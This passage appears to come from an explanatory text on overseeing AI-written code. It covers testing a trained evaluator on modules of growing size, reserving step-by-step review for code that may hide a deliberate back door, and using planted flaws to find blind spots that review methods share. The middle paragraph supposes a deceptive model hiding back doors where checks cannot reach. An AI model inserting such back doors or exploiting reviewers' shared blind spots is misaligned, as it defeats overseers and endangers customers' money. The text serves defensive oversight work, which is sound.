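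The third judgement suits generalisation because experienced programmers often recognise a poor design without being able to list the steps behind their conclusion. She can train the evaluator on small modules that reviewers understand, then test it on medium-sized ones before trusting it on large ones. If its accuracy falls with each increase in size, she should not extend it further. She should also look again at long justifications, because in *VeriGate*, wrong solutions that earned high scores for their steps tended to be longer than wrong solutions that earned low scores.

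She should not rely on generalisation alone to decide whether the code contains a deliberate back door. A mistake could be very costly, and a deceptive model would benefit most from hiding one where nobody can check. Code that can access customers' money deserves step-by-step review, even if that is slow.

She could test whether her methods share blind spots by having programmers plant 40 flaws. Suppose the step-by-step review misses 10 and the trained evaluator misses 12. If their errors were independent, both would miss about three of the same flaws. If both miss the same eight, they tend to fail on the same cases, so their agreement elsewhere is weaker evidence than it seems. Replacing the evaluator with a less accurate one could then make the combined review safer, because an evaluator that missed 14 flaws independently of the step-by-step review would leave only three or four undetected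 by both. The planted flaws would have to resemble the model's own mistakes, though, which is hard to ensure because programmers can only plant flaws they can think of.
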